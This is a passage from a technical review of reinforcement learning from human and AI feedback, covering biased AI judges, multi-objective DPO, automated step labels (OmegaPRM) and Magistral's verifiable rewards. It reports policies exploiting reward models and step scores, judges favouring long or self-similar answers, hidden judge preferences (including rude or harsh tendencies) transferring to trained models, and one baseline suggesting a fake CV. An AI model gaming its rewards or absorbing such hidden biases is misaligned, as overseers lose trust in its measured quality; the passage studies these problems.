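The GRAPE review describes human feedback as noisy but low in bias, and AI feedback as the reverse. This understates human bias, but the distinction matters because adding more labels tends to cancel out random errors but not a systematic preference, such as one for long answers. A large set of cheap labels with that preference can teach it to a model more thoroughly than a small set would.

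Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, list three well-known biases of AI judges: towards longer answers, towards models like themselves, and towards the answer shown first. Simply adding some human labels to a large pile of AI labels does not generally correct these. Instead, they use pairs that have both kinds of label to estimate the error:

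corrected loss = loss on AI labels − average of w · (loss with the AI label − loss with the human label).

The average covers the pairs with both labels, and the weight w allows for differences between those answers and the rest. If the AI labels favor long answers too much, the second term measures this bias and subtracts it. In experiments on sentiment, summarization and dialogue, this correction brought the results close to those from fully human-labelled data.

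The size of these biases varies. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested whether judges from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families favoured their own family's output, and found only small effects. In a small study with non-expert raters, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compared a policy before and after reinforcement learning. By majority vote, AI judges preferred the trained policy in 63.3% of cases and the original in 13.3%. Human raters preferred the trained policy in 50.7% and the original in 8.7%, with many more ties. Both groups favoured the trained policy overall, but the AI judges overstated how often there was a clear winner.

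Training can teach judges to ignore known biases. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) does this by rewarding a judge for reaching the right verdict despite misleading features in the answers. Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar's *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) guarantees a limit on a bias's effect, but only if the bias can be measured.

Some biases may be very hard to notice. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small models write lists of invented syllables or numbers. The judge, usually a copy of the same model with a preference for a particular animal, such as elephants, gave only a score for each list. In 17 of 48 settings, the trained model's preference moved measurably towards the judge's animal, compared with an otherwise identically trained model whose judge preferred a different one. The shifts were small, and in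 several settings the model's answers did not change. But when the judges favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers, some of these tendencies appeared in the trained model's answers.

Asking in both orders would not remove such a bias, because it does not depend on position. Using a judge from a different model family might help, since Kim and Choi detected no transfer in that case. But many developers have good reasons to use a copy of the model they are training. It is cheap, and Lee and colleagues reported gains even when the labeller was the exact model the policy started from. *Grad2Reward* (2026) does the same, using a frozen copy of the starting policy as the judge throughout training.

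## Later work on several goals and on mathematical reasoning

RLHF needs a lot of computing power, partly because it updates every weight of both the reward model and the policy. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sidahmed, Phatale et al., 2024), by a team of 19 that included Rastogi, tests a less demanding version, originally called PERL. It freezes the original weights and trains only small matrices added to them, which on text tasks amount to less than 0.1% of the model's parameters. Training the reward model this way used 43% to 74% of the peak memory of full training and was 1.15 to 1.9 times as fast. Reinforcement learning used 74% to 80% of the memory and was 1.05 to 1.3 times as fast. Quality was about the same on most tasks. The exceptions were questions about images, where accuracy rose by 3.9 points instead of 5.5, and Reddit summaries by the smallest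 model, which were clearly worse.

### One model for several goals

If a user asks how to get a job as a bank teller with a fake identity, the most helpful answer is harmful, and the safest answer is a refusal. Summaries create a milder conflict, since a reward for covering everything favours long summaries and a reward for factual accuracy favours short ones. Developers can combine such rewards using fixed weights, but people want different balances, and each balance would need its own training run. With weights in steps of 0.1 that sum to 1, two goals allow 11 combinations, three allow 66 and four allow 286.

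*Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) trains a single model to balance several goals according to weights given in its prompt. Rastogi is the last of the five authors. At each training step, the method draws a random set of weights and puts them before the user's request, for example "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2". The model writes two answers. A separate reward model for each goal scores both answers without the weights in its input, and the answer with the higher weighted total is treated as the preferred one.

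Suppose answer A scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, and answer B scores 0.4 and 0.9:

| Weights (helpful, harmless) | Total for A | Total for B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.50 | A |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.80 | B |

The same two answers can therefore teach opposite lessons, depending on the prompt. The model learns from each pair through the DPO loss,

L = −log σ(β · log(π(y+ | x′) / π₀(y+ | x′)) − β · log(π(y− | x′) / π₀(y− | x′))),

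where x′ is the request with the weights in front, y+ the preferred answer, y− the other one, and π₀ the model before training. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the other. The method is called online because the model keeps writing new pairs during training.

The team compared it with four alternatives on Anthropic's assistant conversations and on Reddit summaries:

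- Rewarded Soups trains one specialist model per goal by reinforcement learning, then averages their weights in the desired proportions.
- ODPO Soups does the same with specialists trained by online DPO.
- P-MORL also puts the weights in the prompt, but trains with ordinary reinforcement learning.
- Rewards-in-Context puts target scores in the prompt and fine-tunes on the model's own best answers.

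At 11 settings of the weights, the new method offered better combinations of the two rewards than every alternative except ODPO Soups. ODPO Soups reached the highest score on each individual goal, but its specialists did poorly on the goal they had not trained for, which made its compromises worse. According to the abstract, the method dominates existing baselines, but the abstract omits this exception. Averaging specialists is also less practical because a service would have to mix a new model for each user's preferred balance.

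To check whether the policies had merely exploited the reward models, the team also had Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a larger Google model, judge 1,000 responses, and used no human raters. A method won only if its answer was better on one goal and no worse on the other, and if the verdict stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped. The new method's win rate was 3% to 15% higher than the alternatives', with the smallest lead over P-MORL.

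On the bank-teller question, with the weight on helpfulness at 0.8, the model advised against the plan and explained the risks, while P-MORL's model suggested writing a fake CV. But the weights only guide the model's behavior and don't guarantee it. How the weights were sampled in training also had to be tuned for each task. When most of the weights sampled for the assistant task were extreme, the model could be helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. For summaries, sampling mostly even weights made the model stay near one compromise whatever the weights were set to.

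*Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) introduces a new method for selecting training pairs. On a safety dataset, two existing methods made models more harmless but less helpful, while the new method improved both.

### Labelling the steps of a solution

Mathematics problems usually have a known final answer, which makes checking easier. But a wrong final answer doesn't show which step of a long solution was incorrect. Process supervision gives feedback on each step. A process reward model estimates how likely each step is to be correct, while an outcome reward model scores only the end result.

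Training a process reward model requires labels for individual steps. People labeled the steps in PRM800K, the best-known dataset, but human labeling is too expensive to do on a much larger scale. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced OmegaPRM, a method that labels the steps automatically. Rastogi is the last of the twelve authors.

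OmegaPRM builds on an idea from two earlier projects, Math-Shepherd and MiPS: if a model can still get from a partial solution to the right answer, the steps so far are probably sound. The method gives the model the first t steps, has it finish the solution eight times, and compares the results with the known answer:

c_t = number of correct completions / number of completions.

If c_t is above zero, the first t steps count as correct. If all eight completions fail, those steps probably contain a mistake.

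Take an invented problem. A garden measures 12 by 9 metres, and a path one metre wide runs around the outside. Paving costs $20 per square metre with a 10% discount, plus $50 for delivery. What is the total? The model writes:

1. The outer length is 12 + 2 = 14.
2. The outer width is 9 + 2 = 11.
3. The outer area is 14 × 11 = 154.
4. The garden's area is 12 × 9 = 108.
5. The path's area is 154 − 108 = 46.
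6. The paving costs 46 × 20 = 820.
7. After the discount, it costs 738.
8. With delivery, the total is 788.

The right answer is $878, and the first error is in step 6, where the product should be 920. Checking every step in turn would work, as Math-Shepherd and MiPS did, but OmegaPRM uses binary search, which halves the suspect part each time:

| Check after | Correct completions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
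| Step 4 | 5 of 8 | The first error is in steps 5 to 8 |
| Step 6 | 0 of 8 | The first error is in step 5 or 6 |
| Step 5 | 6 of 8 | The first error is step 6 |

This takes three checks and 24 completions, compared with 64 completions for checking after each of the eight steps. For a solution with M steps and k completions per check, the number of completions grows with k · log M instead of k · M. The search can stop at the first error because labels up to that point are enough to train a process reward model.

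The labels are noisy in both directions. If one completion after step 6 redoes the multiplication and reaches $878, the faulty step will pass as correct. A sound step on a hard problem can also fail the test. If the model has only a 10% chance of finishing correctly from that step, all eight attempts will fail 43% of the time. The team reduced both kinds of error by having the model try each question 32 times beforehand and dropping those it always or never solved.

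### Reusing the samples

Binary search alone discards the completions after counting them. OmegaPRM keeps them in a tree, where each node is a partial solution and each branch is a way to continue it. In the example, three of the eight completions after step 4 gave wrong answers. Each of the three is a new faulty solution with the same first four steps, so the method can search it for its first error without starting again from the question.

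To choose which completion to search next, the method favours wrong answers that started from promising partial solutions. These contain mistakes the model should have been able to avoid. The score for a completion r from a partial solution s is

Q(s, r) = 0.5^(1 − c(s)) · 0.9^(length of r / 500),

where c(s) is the share of correct completions from s and the length is in tokens. For a wrong completion of 500 tokens, Q is 0.83 if seven in eight completions from the same point succeed, and 0.49 if only one in eight does. A second term favours partial solutions that the search has seldom visited. The procedure repeats up to 100 times per question.

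With the same computing budget, checking every step produced 200,000 labelled examples, while OmegaPRM produced 15 million. The team trained its process reward models on a random 1.5 million of these. The model trained with the share of correct completions as the label classified 70.1% of test steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for the model trained with that share rounded to right or wrong.

The process reward model did not retrain the model that solved the problems. It only helped to choose among 64 solutions to each problem. Multiplying the scores of a solution's steps gave its weight in a vote on the final answer. These are the results in per cent on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and GSM8K, a set of school word problems:

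| Method | MATH500, Gemini Pro | MATH500, Gemma 2 27B | GSM8K, Gemini Pro | GSM8K, Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No voting | 51.0 | 42.3 | 86.4 | 74.0 |
| Plain majority vote | 67.2 | 54.7 | 92.7 | 90.6 |
| Vote weighted using PRM800K | 67.6 | 57.2 | 92.9 | 91.7 |
| Vote weighted using OmegaPRM | 69.4 | 58.2 | 93.6 | 92.2 |

Majority voting accounts for most of Gemini Pro's rise from 51% to 69.4% on MATH500, the result highlighted in the abstract. OmegaPRM added 2.2 points to a plain majority vote, or 11 of the 500 problems. It still did better than the human labels of PRM800K, and it came first in all four columns of the results table.

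The abstract also describes the process as free of human intervention, but this is true only of the step labels. Luo and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that the method needs questions with known answers and would have to change for open-ended tasks.

### The dispute over step-level rewards

Seven months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had tried process reward models and tree search while developing its reasoning model, R1, and had dropped both. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives three reasons for dropping process reward models. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. It is also hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human ones don't scale. Finally, the model being trained learns to exploit the reward model, and retraining the reward model takes more computing power and complicates training.

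Tree search ran into different problems. A text can continue in far more ways than there are moves in chess, so DeepSeek capped how far each branch could extend, but the search could then get stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also depended on a second model to judge unfinished solutions, and that model was hard to train well enough to keep improving the first.

This only partly contradicts OmegaPRM. DeepSeek found that process reward models were good at ranking finished answers, which is how Luo's team used theirs. It found them not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning, which Luo's team did not test. OmegaPRM used tree search to label steps, while DeepSeek used it to find better solutions for training. DeepSeek published no figures for its failed attempts and said they did not prove that the methods could not work.

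Other researchers continued to build on automatic step labels. *MM-PRM* (2025), which applies process supervision to problems with images, calls tree search the most effective way to produce these labels. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes similar methods for code, where running the program helps show which steps worked.

According to *P2S* (2026), however, estimating a step's value from sampled completions takes a prohibitive amount of computation as solutions grow longer. Every sample has to run to the final answer, and R1 used an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem on a set of 2024 competition questions. OmegaPRM's scoring formula, by comparison, measured length in units of 500 tokens.

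Another remaining risk is that a policy will exploit the step scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes process rewards as denser than outcome rewards but harder to collect and easier to exploit if they are faulty. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) adds that they can make training unstable and reasoning needlessly long. *VeriGate* (2026) therefore keeps the final-answer check as the reliable signal and tries to add step scores without weakening it.

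*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a language model to judge whether a solution's final answer is correct, and rewards it only for judging correctly. The model writes out its reasoning before giving its verdict. Because checking the solution's steps helps it reach the right verdict, training also makes it better at checking steps, so separate labels for each step may not be necessary.

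On this evidence, step-level feedback is useful for choosing among answers and perhaps as a supplement in training. The case for using it as the main reward in large-scale reinforcement learning is much weaker.

### Magistral and verifiable rewards

The main alternative is a verifiable reward, which is computed by a fixed check, such as comparing an answer with the known correct one. Mistral's Magistral report describes this approach in detail. One of its core contributors is an Abhinav Rastogi who may well be the Google researcher.

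Rastogi and colleagues trained Magistral Medium by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it another model's reasoning. Each answer earned points as follows:

| Check | Reward |
|---|---|
| The answer follows the required format | 0.1 (otherwise 0, and grading stops) |
| The final answer is correct | 0.9 |
| Problem, reasoning and answer are in the same language | 0.1 |
| The answer is close to or over the length limit | a penalty of up to 0.1 |

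For mathematics, a program puts both answers into a standard form before comparing them, so that different ways of writing the same value count as equal. Code must pass all 20 randomly chosen tests. The language reward addresses a side effect of earlier training runs, in which the model mixed English, Chinese and Russian words in its reasoning.

The training algorithm, a version of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several answers to the same problem. Suppose the model writes eight answers in the right format and two are correct. Leaving language and length aside, the correct answers score 1.0 and the others 0.1, for an average of 0.325. The algorithm makes the correct answers more probable in proportion to their lead of 0.675 over the average, and the others less probable in proportion to their shortfall of 0.225. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the model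 can't learn from comparing them, so the algorithm discards the group. Mistral also removed the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, because the model drifted far anyway and computing the penalty took a lot of computation.

This made the choice of problems important. The team began with 699,000 mathematics problems and kept 38,000. They removed proofs, which a simple program can't check, and problems that were too easy or too hard. They also removed problems where most of a model's attempts gave the same answer but it differed from the official one, because the official answer was then probably wrong.

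The table gives the results in per cent. AIME is an American competition for strong school students, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Test | Before training | Magistral Medium | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.8 | 73.6 | 79.8 |
| AIME 2024, majority of 64 answers | 43.4 | 90.0 | 86.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 21.2 | 64.9 | 70.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (version 5) | 29.1 | 59.4 | 65.9 |
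| GPQA | 59.6 | 70.8 | 71.5 |

In a separate experiment with a 24-billion-parameter model, training on either mathematics or code also improved performance on the other. Training only on mathematics raised the model's LiveCodeBench score from 22.7% to 38.3%, and training only on code raised its AIME 2024 score from 32.2% to 49.7%.

Mistral also tried a more detailed reward for code, which gave partial credit for the share of tests passed. Training wasted a third as much data, but the final LiveCodeBench score was 2% lower. The team suspected that partial credit had rewarded wrong programs. This is another case in which a more detailed reward did not produce a better model, although it was not process supervision, since the tests ran on finished programs.

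Mistral and DeepSeek disagreed about whether small models gain more from reinforcement learning or from imitating a larger model. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning and 72.6% after imitating R1. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model scored 65.8% after reinforcement learning, 65.4% after imitation, and 70.7% after imitation followed by reinforcement learning. The starting models and teachers were different, so both results may be right.

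AIME scores like these are now mainly of historical interest. By late 2026 the strongest models had gone well beyond competition problems and were proving results that had long been open.
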